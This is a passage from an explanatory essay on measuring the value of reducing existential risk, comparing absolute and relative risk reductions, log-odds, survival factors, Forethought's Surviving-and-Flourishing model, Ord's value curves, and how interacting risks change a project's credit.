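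People who agree on the share of risk a programme removes may still disagree about whether it is worth its cost. If it removes 5% of the risk, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% credits it with a reduction of 0.05 percentage points, while a pessimist who puts it at 20% credits it with a full point. With 8 billion people alive, those reductions would avert 4 million and 80 million expected deaths respectively.

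### Restoring the level

Suppose an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity this century, and a new telescope would halve that chance. The telescope's relative reduction is 50%, ten times that of the AI programme. Its absolute reduction is 0.00005 percentage points, while the AI programme's is one percentage point, or 20,000 times as much. Eliminating the asteroid risk would only double the telescope's absolute reduction.

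The telescope might still be worth buying. Its tiny reduction in risk would prevent about 4,000 expected deaths among people now alive, which would justify a modest price. But nobody could tell this from the 50% figure, which would be the same whether the danger were one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

The 80,000 Hours system prevents this mistake by scoring scale separately. It rates "Identify all risky asteroids" as equal in scale to lowering extinction risk by 0.00001%, and eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics as equal to lowering extinction risk by 10%, which is a million times as much. The solvability scale covers a range of only ten thousand, so even the highest possible solvability score could not make up the difference unless the asteroid project were also far more neglected.

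Cotton-Barratt (2015) applied the same principle to AI in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, multiplying the probability of facing a problem by the probability that one more unit of work would solve it. He compared the danger from human-level AI arriving within 20 years with the danger from AI arriving 20 to 70 years later. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, gave a median estimate that the early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as the late one. But they also expected the later problem to receive ten times as many resources before anyone needed the solution, and they judged current work to be 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem. Extra work on the early problem was therefore about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3). Comparing only the chances of solving each problem would have put the ratio at 15, while comparing only how likely each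 problem was would have favoured the late one.

These numbers came from between five and eight people, whose answers varied widely. The result also assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work later. When Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that each field grows in proportion to the work already done, the later problem came out about one and a half times as valuable.

Restoring the level also requires a consistent definition of the problem. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay about back-of-the-envelope estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, shows how widening the definition can inflate a score. An advocate starts with a plan to vaccinate 100 people, then redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone, whom nobody can reach. The problem is now about a thousand times as large. If an evaluator assumes that tractability can fall by at most a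 factor of 100, the plan appears ten times as valuable. In fact tractability has fallen a thousandfold, because the money still vaccinates the same 100 people, so the plan's value has not changed.

A similar mistake is possible with AI risk. According to the essay, technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, probably couldn't reduce the danger from rogue AI to nearly zero, however much is done. If such research could address only a third of the danger, and each doubling of the research solves 5% of that third, a doubling removes about 1.7% of AI risk. An evaluator who multiplied the 5% by the whole risk would overstate the benefit threefold.

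### Log-odds of survival

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a related measure, the log-odds of humanity's survival, in his 2022 post about "death with dignity". According to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, he argues that humanity is very likely doomed because aligning AI is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible strategy for it. He says people should try to maximise the log-odds of survival, and should think of this as dying with more dignity. The reply accepts the first two claims for the sake of argument but objects that the talk of dignity is depressing and demotivating.

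If p is the probability of survival, the odds of survival are p / (1 − p), and a project that raises the probability from p₀ to p₁ gains

log₂[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log₂[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits, and doubling the odds gains one bit. The table compares four projects that each add one percentage point to the chance of survival.

| Chance of survival | Absolute reduction in risk | Relative reduction in risk | Gain in log-odds |
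|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 1.0% | 1.01 bits |
| 50% to 51% | 1 point | 2% | 0.06 bits |
| 80% to 81% | 1 point | 5% | 0.09 bits |
| 98% to 99% | 1 point | 50% | 1.01 bits |

Moving from 1% to 2% produces a log-odds gain nearly 18 times as large as moving from 50% to 51%. But this gain doesn't measure value, because all four projects remove one point of risk and are therefore worth the same in expectation if the future at stake is the same.

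Ranking projects by their average gain in log-odds can also lead to the wrong choice when a project might fail. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. One project would certainly raise it to 2%, while another has an even chance of raising it to 3.5% or doing nothing. The risky project gives the higher overall chance of survival, 2.25%, so someone who wants humanity to survive should choose it. But the safe project has the higher average gain in log-odds, 1.01 bits against 0.92.

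Log-odds are arguably a better measure of effort. When people are nearly certain to fail at a hard problem, a great deal of good work may barely change their chance of success. The same work could change it much more if success and failure were about equally likely. If each unit of work adds the same amount to the log-odds, work that would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 51% would raise a 1% chance only to 1.04%. Measuring by log-odds gives equal credit in both cases, which may be fairer to the people who did the work.

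Whether effort follows this curve depends on how the problem's possible difficulties are distributed. Under logarithmic returns, they are spread evenly across doublings of effort, so each doubling adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success. If they instead cluster around a middle value in a suitable bell shape, each doubling adds the same amount to the log-odds. There is no good evidence about which distribution fits AI safety, so log-odds track effort only for someone who already has reason to believe in the bell shape.

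For most of the risk levels discussed so far, the choice makes little practical difference. Removing 5% of a 2% risk gains 0.075 bits, and removing 5% of a 20% risk gains 0.092. The simple percentage describes tractability almost as well and is much easier to estimate. But the percentage becomes a poor guide to effort when catastrophe is nearly certain. Removing 5% of a 99% risk would raise the chance of survival from 1% to almost 6%, and nobody should expect that to take the same work as lowering a 2% risk to 1.9%.

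## The case for the share of future value secured

In Forethought's paper against Maxipok, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi use a hypothetical case they call Strong World Government. In this case, terrorist groups could build a weapon able to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1% chance of this happening in the coming century. The world's governments could eliminate the danger by forming a strong world government, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

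The world government does well on every measure of risk. It removes one percentage point of risk, which is 100% of the risk from this source, and its survival factor is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. But if it also reduces the value of a surviving future from 100 units to 95, it lowers expected value from 99 units (a 99% chance of 100) to 95, and so does more harm than good.

The argument for scoring projects by expected value is that reducing risk is only a means to an end. People want humanity to survive because they expect the future to be worth having, so a score should count that worth directly. The score can then account for harmful side effects, as in this case, and credit projects that improve the future without making it safer. Beckstead (2013) defended a broad version of this view in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, arguing that the path our descendants' development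 takes over the very long run matters most in expectation, and that changes to that path need not involve existential risk.

The drawback of this measure is that someone has to estimate what the future is worth. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that how much priority extinction risk deserves may depend on exactly how good survival is, so it isn't enough to be confident that survival is good.

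### What it means for a future to be worth 10%

Forethought's scale runs from extinction at 0% to the best feasible future at 100%. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, a series written partly with Fin Moorhouse) defines the values in between by comparing futures with gambles. A guaranteed future has a value of p if it is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. A future worth 10% is therefore as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

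This definition works only for moral views that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. One axiom requires that for any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that certain outcomes can't be compared on some moral views, and on those views a future may have no percentage.

Like the Celsius scale, this scale has two fixed points and allows values outside them. A future better than the one at the 99.99th centile would be worth more than 100%, and a future worse than extinction would have a negative value.

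### Deriving the model

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell derived the model of Surviving and Flourishing for Forethought in 2025. They define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Their first step is to divide the expected value (EV) of an action at the year 2100:

EV = EV(near-term) + EV(future)

This assumes that total value is the sum of the values of different periods. MacAskill and Trammell then drop the near-term part, because longtermists hold that the best action must be close to the best for the future after 2100. As a result, the deaths of people now alive count in the model only through their effects on later centuries.

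The next step divides the future according to whether humanity survives this century. The vertical bar means "given that":

EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future | survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future | no survival)

"Survival" means that nothing has happened by 2100 to lock in a future of zero value, so the equation's term for non-survival is zero by definition.

Humanity must also survive for a much longer period afterwards, such as the next billion years. If it gets through this century but dies out during that period, it misses nearly all of the possible future, so MacAskill and Trammell treat the value of that outcome as roughly zero. This leaves three factors:

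EV(future) ≈ P(survival this century) × P(survival later | survival this century) × EV(future | survival in both periods)

They assume that nobody today can change the chance of survival in later centuries, and that this chance is the same for every action under comparison. Dividing every option by the same number doesn't affect their order, so they divide by it. The remaining factors are Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F):

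EV′(future) ≈ S × F

The division makes the scores of longtermist projects larger without changing their ranking. For example, the AI safety programme described earlier raises S from 0.72 to 0.729 when F is 10%, so S × F rises by 0.09 percentage points. If humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving the later centuries, the programme secures half as much, or 0.045 points of best feasible value. The difference matters to a funder who wants to know how much value a million dollars buys.

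Forethought admits that the assumption about later centuries isn't strictly true. MacAskill and Trammell think relaxing it would, if anything, strengthen their case for work on F, because they expect projects that make later centuries safer to resemble work on F more than work on S.

Finally, MacAskill and Trammell count a future as lost if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If survival meant avoiding a value of exactly zero, preventing a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals would count as work on F, because the resulting future would probably not be worth exactly zero. So would almost everything else that longtermists now do. The boundary has some odd effects. An AI takeover that left 0.05% of the best feasible value would lower S, while one that left 2% would lower F. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering also come under F, because their value is far below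 zero. MacAskill and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that distinction too unclear.

Moving the boundary of what counts as an existential catastrophe has little effect on expected value, even when it greatly changes the level of risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of an AI takeover that leaves a future worth 0.5%, and a 70% chance of a future worth 12%. Someone who counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe puts the risk at 30% and the expected value at 0.7 × 12%, or 8.4%. Someone who counts it as survival puts the risk at 20%. The surviving futures are then worth about 10.56% on average, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10.56%, or about 8.45%.

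### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi split the value of a project into the part that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe and the part that comes from changing the future if there is no catastrophe. Forethought gives their formula as

ΔEVx = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Here x is the action being evaluated, and b is the baseline action of wasting the time or money instead. ΔEVx is the gain in expected value from doing x rather than b. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone does x, and Kx is the expected value of the future if they do x and no catastrophe occurs. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline.

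If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value is PxKx with the action and PbKb without it. Adding and subtracting PxKb in the difference PxKx − PbKb gives (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb). MacAskill and Assadi call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact.

In Strong World Government, Pb is 0.99 and Px is 1. If Kb is 10% of the best feasible value, Kx is 9.5%. The existential impact is 0.01 × 10%, a gain of 0.1 percentage points, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (9.5% − 10%), a loss of 0.5 points, for a total loss of 0.4 points. The world government would be worth forming if it made the future less than 1% worse, or if the risk from terrorism were above 5%.

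A project that only reduces risk can also have a trajectory impact, because the worlds it saves may differ from the worlds that would have survived anyway. MacAskill and Trammell give an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and F is 19%. In a badly run world, the risk is 38% and F is 1%. The overall risk is 20%, and 95% of the catastrophes happen in badly run worlds. The worlds a project saves therefore have an average F of 1.9% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%).

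Suppose a project removes a twentieth of the risk in both kinds of world, which lowers the overall risk from 20% to 19%. Without the project, the surviving worlds would be worth 12.025% on average, because most of the worlds lost are badly run. The project's existential impact is 0.01 × 12.025%, or about 0.12 points. But most of the worlds it saves are also badly run, which lowers the average to 11.9%. The trajectory impact is 0.81 × (11.9% − 12.025%), a loss of about 0.101 points. The total gain is 0.019 points, so an evaluator who reported the existential impact alone would overstate the project's value more than sixfold.

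Higher risk could also go with a more valuable future if civilisation survives. MacAskill and Trammell consider the possibility that a given amount of computing power can support far more intelligence than anyone now knows. AI would then become dangerous more quickly, but a surviving civilisation could do more good with its computers. They think this effect is probably weaker than the opposite one, though they call the matter debatable.

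### The future as an area under a curve

F compresses everything that happens after this century into one number. Ord's curve of value over time keeps more of the detail. If humanity produces v(t) per year at time t, lasts for τ years and averages v̄ per year, the area under the curve is

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄τ

Ord's framework requires that value can be added up and that each part of it belongs to a particular time. Total happiness minus total suffering meets both conditions, but the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives doesn't, because the effect of one more life today on that average would depend on how well people live in other centuries. Ord gives later value the same weight as earlier value.

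He then considers four simple ways to change the curve. An advancement makes everything happen a little earlier. A speed-up makes all progress permanently faster. A gain adds a fixed amount of value to every year, while an enhancement multiplies every year's value by the same factor.

The table compares these changes with a higher chance of survival. In the invented example, humanity lasts a million years. It produces 1 unit of value per year today (v₀), 10 in its final year (vτ), and 8 on average, so the whole future is worth 8 million units. The formulas leave out near-term risk, as before, and assume that humanity's end date is fixed, perhaps by the death of the Sun.

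| Change | Value added | Size in the example | Units added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δ years | (vτ − v₀)δ | 1 year | 9 |
| Speed-up by a factor γ | (vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ | 1% faster | about 19,800 |
| Gain of g units per year | gτ | 0.01 units per year | 10,000 |
| Enhancement by a factor γ | (γ − 1)v̄τ | 1% better | 80,000 |
| Chance of survival multiplied by γ | (γ − 1)v̄τ | 80% to 81% | 100,000 |

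Advancing progress by one year adds little value because it only replaces one year at today's level with one year at the final level. Raising the chance of survival by about one part in a million would add as much.

If dangerous technology would end humanity, faster progress may also bring the end closer. A one-year advancement would then reduce the value of the future by 1 unit, because humanity would lose a year at today's level. The 1% speed-up would reduce it by about 79,200 units, because humanity would spend less time at every level.

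An enhancement and a rise in the chance of survival have the same formula because both multiply the expected value of the future. If p is the chance of survival, that expected value is pV. Multiplying p by γ gives γpV. Multiplying v(t) by γ at every time raises the area from V to γV, so the expected value is again γpV. A rise from 80% to 81% in the chance of survival therefore increases expected value by as much as a permanent 1.25% improvement. In the S × F model, multiplying either factor by the same amount has the same effect.

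The two projects are equal only in expected value. Among a hundred worlds that each have an 80% chance of survival, the enhancement makes eighty slightly better on average, while the safety project saves one that would otherwise have lost everything. Someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes could reasonably prefer the safety project.

A true enhancement is also harder to achieve, because it must be an improvement that nobody would have made later. People invented farming independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. Ord thinks the best candidates for lasting enhancements are improvements to humanity's values shortly before those values become locked in. It is easier to make a lasting difference by preventing an existential catastrophe, because such a catastrophe is irreversible by definition.

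### Choosing the denominator

An evaluator can divide a gain in expected value by the value of the best feasible future or by the value the future is currently expected to have. If the evaluator's beliefs stay the same and the expected value is positive, both methods rank projects in the same order, because each method uses a single divisor for all projects.

The methods differ when people disagree about how good the future will be. If an optimist puts F at 50% and a pessimist puts it at 5%, the optimist credits the AI programme with 0.45 percentage points of best feasible value and the pessimist with 0.045. Both agree that it raises expected value by 1.25%. The proportional gain is therefore easier to agree on, but it leaves out their tenfold disagreement about how much the programme achieves.

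The share of best feasible value also depends heavily on which future counts as the best. MacAskill and Moorhouse say humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Someone who believed that humanity could never leave the Milky Way would put the same society's share at 100%.

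Moral views can change the answer just as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which people throughout the solar system live free and happy lives. In their illustration, this future is worth 0.01% of the best feasible one if value has no upper limit, but 80% on views that set a fairly low limit. A project that shifts one percentage point of probability from extinction to this utopia therefore secures 0.0001 points of best feasible value in the first case and 0.8 points, or 8,000 times as much, in the second.

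An evaluator who is unsure which view is right might average across them. With one unlimited view and two limited ones, all equally likely, the utopia would be worth about 53% of the best feasible future. But this calculation sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, which assumes that the difference between the two matters equally on each. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject that assumption. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to discover that the part of the universe humanity could affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the discovery would have cut the unlimited view's weight in decisions about actions of a known size by a factor of more than a billion, a result MacAskill and Moorhouse find absurd. They think it more plausible to scale the views so that the value of possible outcomes varies equally widely on each. A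 share of best feasible value is therefore much easier to defend within one moral view than as an average across several.

The best feasible future has to stay fixed once an evaluator has chosen it. Suppose a project makes every possible future 1% better. If the evaluator recalculates the best feasible future after the project, it also becomes 1% better, so every share stays the same and the project appears to achieve nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this by defining the best feasible future using the probabilities that a much better-informed observer would assign, and keeping it as the benchmark.

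A low percentage can also give the wrong impression of a future. Moorhouse warns in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one may sound barren or neutral. It could still be far better than the world today, and its joy and freedom would be just as real.

### Choosing the zero

Because MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference life from Earth makes, the zero point depends on what would happen without that life. Aliens might settle the same region of space. Suppose that without us they would use a fraction A of the resources we would have used, and would use them equally well. Suppose also that the two civilisations would share those resources evenly if they met. Some of the value we create would then only replace value the aliens would have created.

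If f is the expected value of our future and f* is the value of the best feasible one, both calculated without aliens, Forethought gives the adjusted figure as

F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2)

With f at 10% of f* and A at 50%, F falls from 10% to about 7.7%.

Aliens also complicate the definition of survival. An AI system that killed everyone and filled space with worthless structures would keep the aliens out, so its effect on the universe would be well below zero. The original definition would count that outcome as survival with a very bad future, and preventing it would be work on F. When MacAskill and Trammell compare work on F with work to prevent such a takeover, they avoid this problem by setting zero at the value of the takeover, so that preventing it still counts as work on survival.

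### When the expected future is negative

The S × F model assumes that F is positive. If F were −10%, raising S from 0.72 to 0.729 would lower the expected value of the future from −7.2% to −7.29%, even though the programme would still remove the same amount of risk and have the same survival factor of 1.0125.

When the expected value of the future is negative, the proportional gain has the wrong sign. Dividing a loss of 0.09 points by an expected value of −7.2% gives +1.25%, which looks like an improvement. The proportional gain is also unreliable when the expected value is close to zero. If the future were worth only 0.01% of the best feasible one in expectation, a gain of 0.09 points would be an increase of 900%. The share of best feasible value avoids both problems because it divides by the value of the best feasible future, which is still large and positive. It correctly shows a loss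 of 0.09 points in the first case and a gain of 0.09 points in the second.

Philosophers disagree about whether the future will be good on balance. Derek Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen remarks that "might" falls far short of "will". David Benatar argues that it would be better if there were no more people, or no conscious life at all. Others point to the suffering that humans cause animals. Mogensen includes that suffering in the value of the future, along with the interests of any other being that matters morally.

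Even if F is positive on average, it could be negative in the worlds a project saves. Suppose the well-run worlds in the earlier example were worth 22% and the badly run ones −2%. The average across all worlds would still be 10%. But since 95% of the saved worlds would be badly run, the saved worlds would be worth −0.8% on average, and saving them would do harm. Forethought mentions this possibility because a world with a high risk of catastrophe may also have a high risk of extreme suffering.

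MacAskill and Assadi argue that badness may have no lower limit. In a future they call "Common-sense Infernotopia", all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone could leave this future as it is, or create a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or produce ten times as many suffering beings. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, the technology is worth creating only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this fairly plausible, and add that any hell could be made twice as bad by making it much bigger.

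Many people don't think that making a wonderful society ten times larger makes it ten times better, which suggests that goodness may have an upper limit. If goodness is limited and badness isn't, even a tiny chance of the worst futures can outweigh everything else. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If a happy civilisation around one star is close to the upper limit, the worst feasible future would be more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best is above it. The expected value of survival would then be negative if the chance of that worst future were higher than about 1 in 10²².

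MacAskill and Assadi present this result as a problem for the view that goodness has a low limit, not as a reason to welcome extinction. But it also shows that a score based on expected value can depend on the difference between probabilities that nobody can tell apart. On this view, whether preventing extinction is good or bad depends on whether a probability is 1 in 10²¹ or 1 in 10²³.

Less extreme assumptions lead to a similar difficulty. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, the worst feasible future has a value of −1 on two moral views and −10,000 on a third, where goodness is limited but badness isn't. If the three views are weighted equally, its average value is −3,334. If the only other possible future were the common-sense utopia, with an average value of 0.533, about a 1 in 6,250 chance of the worst future would make the expected value negative. The −10,000 is only an illustration,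 but anyone who gives the third view even a modest probability needs some estimate of how bad the worst futures could be.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that such futures are likely. If a life is worse than nothing when the person living it would prefer to die, and future beings can end their lives, few such lives should exist. The commenter makes an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. This is a good reason to think vast hells are improbable, but it can't make them improbable enough to settle the matter on the most extreme view. It also assumes that these beings would be free to die, which whoever controlled them might not allow.

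MacAskill gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of comparable happiness, but he suspects, though he is far from certain, that creating good is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering. Moorhouse says the series leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because he or MacAskill thinks they are very unlikely.

A negative expected value wouldn't by itself justify causing or permitting extinction. The S × F model leaves out the lives of the 8 billion people alive today, and Ord's framework doesn't cover personal freedoms or rules that nobody may break. MacAskill also says his approach doesn't require people to maximise value whatever the means.

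Raising F is worthwhile whether F is positive or negative. If S is 0.72, raising F from −10% to −9% adds 0.72 percentage points of the best feasible value, as much as raising it from 10% to 11%. Someone unsure whether the future will be good on balance can therefore be confident that making surviving futures better is worthwhile, but not equally confident about making survival more likely.

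## Other risks in the same period

Humanity gets through a century only if it survives every danger in it. If the dangers are independent, so that one catastrophe would make another neither more nor less likely, the chance of survival is

S = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

where each r is the risk from one danger. A project that takes D percentage points off one risk raises S by D times the chance of surviving all the others. The AI safety programme adds 0.9 points when the other risks total 10%, as before. When they total 60%, survival rises from 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% to 0.81 × 0.40 = 32.4%, so the same programme adds only 0.4 points.

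The last column of the table assumes, as before, that a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one.

| Other risks | Chance of survival | Points added | Relative reduction in total risk | Survival factor | Share of best feasible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% to 81% | 1 | 5% | 1.0125 | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 72% to 72.9% | 0.9 | 3.2% | 1.0125 | 0.09 points |
| 60% | 32% to 32.4% | 0.4 | 0.6% | 1.0125 | 0.04 points |
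| 99% | 0.8% to 0.81% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.0125 | 0.001 points |

The relative reduction in total risk falls the most, about five-hundredfold from the first row to the last, because other dangers both reduce the number of percentage points removed and increase the total risk in the denominator. The survival factor doesn't change, and the relative reduction in AI risk stays at 5% because its calculation excludes other dangers.

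### The 0.01% fund

Linch Zhang proposed a "0.01% fund" that would judge projects by how many basis points of existential risk they removed. A commenter objected that a project's score would then depend on dangers it doesn't address. Eliminating a 1% risk removes 100 basis points if there are no other risks. If other risks total 99%, it lowers total risk from 99.01% to 99%, which is only 1 basis point. The commenter suggested scoring projects by the factor by which they multiply the chance of survival, which is 1/0.99 in both cases, an increase of about 1%. People with very different views about the other dangers could then agree on the score. Zhang found this reasonable but had not settled on either measure. He had chosen absolute points partly for simplicity and partly because they were easier to compare with figures from other funders, such as Open Philanthropy.

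Another reader thought that total risk in the second case should fall from 100% to 99%. Adding 1% and 99% would give that result, but the sum counts some futures twice. The commenter's example was a 1% risk of a biological catastrophe in 2030, followed by a 99% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2040 if humanity is still there. The chance of surviving both is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%. Removing the biological risk raises it only to 1%, because 99 of every 100 futures rescued in 2030 end in 2040 anyway.

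Those ninety-nine futures are also the main problem with the commenter's proposal. The number of points a project adds to total survival is

S₀ × (survival factor − 1)

where S₀ is the chance of survival without the project. A factor of 1.0125 adds a full point when S₀ is 80% and a hundredth of a point when it is 0.8%. For the AI programme, that is the difference between averting 80 million expected deaths and averting 800,000. If it costs $10 billion, the price per death averted is $125 or $12,500, and a funder who saw only the factor couldn't tell which. The same goes for the long-term future, because very little of its value remains in expectation when other risks are at 99%. Thorstad counts ignoring background risk as one of three common mistakes in valuing this kind of work, and he has dangers in later centuries in mind as well.

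Like the relative reduction, the survival factor therefore needs a baseline. Its baseline is the chance of surviving all risks, which is harder to estimate than the risk from one source.

### Choosing which risk to work on

A funder who has already decided to spend money on existential risk does not need S₀ to choose between projects. S₀ is the same for every project, so the one with the highest survival factor also adds the most percentage points to total survival. The percentage-point reduction in the risk a project targets is a less reliable guide.

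In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord measures the importance of an existential risk by its contribution to total risk. With independent risks of 20% and 10%, eliminating the larger lowers the total by 18 percentage points and eliminating the smaller lowers it by 8, so a risk twice as likely is 2.25 times as important. In general, the importance of eliminating a risk is proportional to its odds, r / (1 − r). *A critique of The Precipice*, which calls the book's mathematics of combined risks very solid, compares a 1 in 6 chance of extinction from AI with a 1 in 100,000 chance from an asteroid. Eliminating the AI risk is about 17,000 times as valuable by the ratio of the probabilities and 20,000 times as valuable by the ratio of the odds.

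Ord also proposes a Principle of Proportionality, under which the world should divide its resources among risks in proportion to their contributions to total risk. It applies when the risks are equally tractable or when nobody can compare their tractability. The 20% and 10% risks contribute 18 and 8 percentage points, so the larger would get 69% of the money, compared with 67% if the shares followed the probabilities. According to the critique, the book contains no proof of the principle, and in the article that appears to be its source, Owen Cotton-Barratt only conjectures that it is optimal.

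A project can reduce its own risk by much less than another project does and still reduce total risk by more. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) describes two dangers, which humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first removes 5 points of its own risk, a relative reduction of about 5%, and the second removes 40 points, a relative reduction of 67%. But the first project is better because it gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both dangers (9% × 40%), while the second gives a 3.2% chance (4% × 80%). The first project's survival factor is 2.25, and the second's is 2.

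Elga, Zhu and Griffiths then tested whether people see this. Participants played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three independent risks. For each risk, they learned the chance of disaster and how many percentage points the whole budget would take off it. The best strategy gives more money to risks with a lower ratio of the chance of survival to that number of points. The 2,072 people included in the analysis rightly favoured the risks that money could reduce most, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

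In one version of the experiment, participants could see each disaster's survival factor, which is how many times higher the chance of avoiding it would be if that disaster received the whole budget. This did not improve their decisions. About 59% of these participants failed a check on whether they were following the task, compared with 35% in the original version. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans for dividing the budget, each labelled with the overall risk it would remove, so that nobody would have to combine the factors in their head.

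These participants were American volunteers from an online panel, not policymakers, and the dangers they considered were extreme. A commenter calculated that in the paper's example task, humanity started with a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. Elga replied with calculations for lower risks. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first adds 10% more to the chance of surviving both than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80%, it adds about 24% more. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when every risk is below 10%, and noted that Ord makes a similar point about risks very close to zero in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Estimates of a project's effect are usually uncertain by far more than 24%, so the correction will seldom change the choice between two projects unless one of the risks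 is very high.

### Dividing the credit between two programmes

When two programmes each make a large difference, the percentage points an evaluator credits to each depend on which one they count first. If an AI programme halves a 20% risk and a biosecurity programme halves a 60% risk from engineered pandemics, together they raise the chance of survival from 0.80 × 0.40 = 32% to 0.90 × 0.70 = 63%, a gain of 31 percentage points.

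| Method of counting | AI programme | Biosecurity programme | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| AI programme first | 4 | 27 | 31 |
| Biosecurity programme first | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Each as if it came second | 7 | 27 | 34 |

Each programme achieves more when the other is in place, because a future saved from one risk is then less likely to be lost to the other. If both organisations report what they would achieve alone, their figures add up to 28 points, 3 fewer than the 31 they achieve together. If each assumes that the other's work will happen anyway, the figures add up to 34. A funder who has to divide the credit could average what each programme adds when it is counted first and when it is counted second, which gives the AI programme 5.5 points and the biosecurity programme 25.5.

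The survival factors are 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 and 0.70/0.40 = 1.75, regardless of which risk is reduced first. Multiplying them gives about 1.97, which accounts for the full increase in survival from 32% to 63% without double counting.

The order hardly matters for small projects. The AI programme that cuts AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 0.99 points if it comes before a project that halves a separate 1% risk, and by 0.995 points if it comes after.

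Survival factors can be multiplied only when the programmes work on separate risks. Suppose safer laboratories and a detection network each halve the same 1% risk. Each then has a survival factor of about 1.005, and multiplying both by the original chance of survival gives a result slightly above 100%. For programmes like these, an evaluator should instead multiply the shares of the risk that remain. The evaluator therefore has to know whether two programmes guard against different catastrophes or against different steps towards the same one.

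### Risks that are not independent

If two dangers are linked, their separate probabilities don't determine how much a project achieves. Suppose AI risk is 20% and other risks are 60%. At one extreme, AI would cause a catastrophe only in futures that something else would have destroyed anyway. Survival is then 40% with or without the AI programme, so the programme's survival factor is 1. At the other extreme, the two catastrophes never threaten the same future, and the programme raises survival from 20% to 21%, a factor of 1.05. If the risks are independent, the programme adds 0.4 percentage points, a factor of 1.0125.

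A common cause, such as bad government, could easily produce overlap. Suppose again that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, AI risk is now 5% and other risks total 25%, while in the badly run world they are 35% and 95%. The averages are still 20% and 60%. A programme that removes a twentieth of the AI risk in either world still lowers the average from 20% to 19%, but most of the AI catastrophes it prevents are in the badly run world, where something else will probably end humanity. It adds only 0.14 percentage points to the total chance of survival, multiplying it by 1.0037. Someone who relied on the factor of 1.0125 because it didn't depend on other risks would overstate the proportional gain more than threefold.

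One danger can also make another worse. The encyclopedia entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which might pose little existential risk directly but could raise international tensions and so set off an AI race. As an invented example, suppose the chance of severe tensions is 50%, and AI risk is 30% with them and 10% without. A diplomatic programme that lowers the chance of tensions to 45% cuts AI risk from 20% to 19%, as much as the safety programme does. An evaluator who multiplied one factor for each existential threat could miss this benefit entirely, because tensions are not themselves an existential threat. Ord's book treats such conditions separately, as risk factors.

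It may not be possible to list the dangers one by one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" path on which many smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust, until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. No single disruption has its own probability of ending civilisation, so there is no obvious set of risks to multiply.

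The absolute gain and the survival factor still have a clear meaning in these cases if an evaluator estimates the total chance of survival with and without the project. The evaluator can no longer simplify the estimate by looking at one danger and ignoring the rest.

### When a catastrophe leaves survivors

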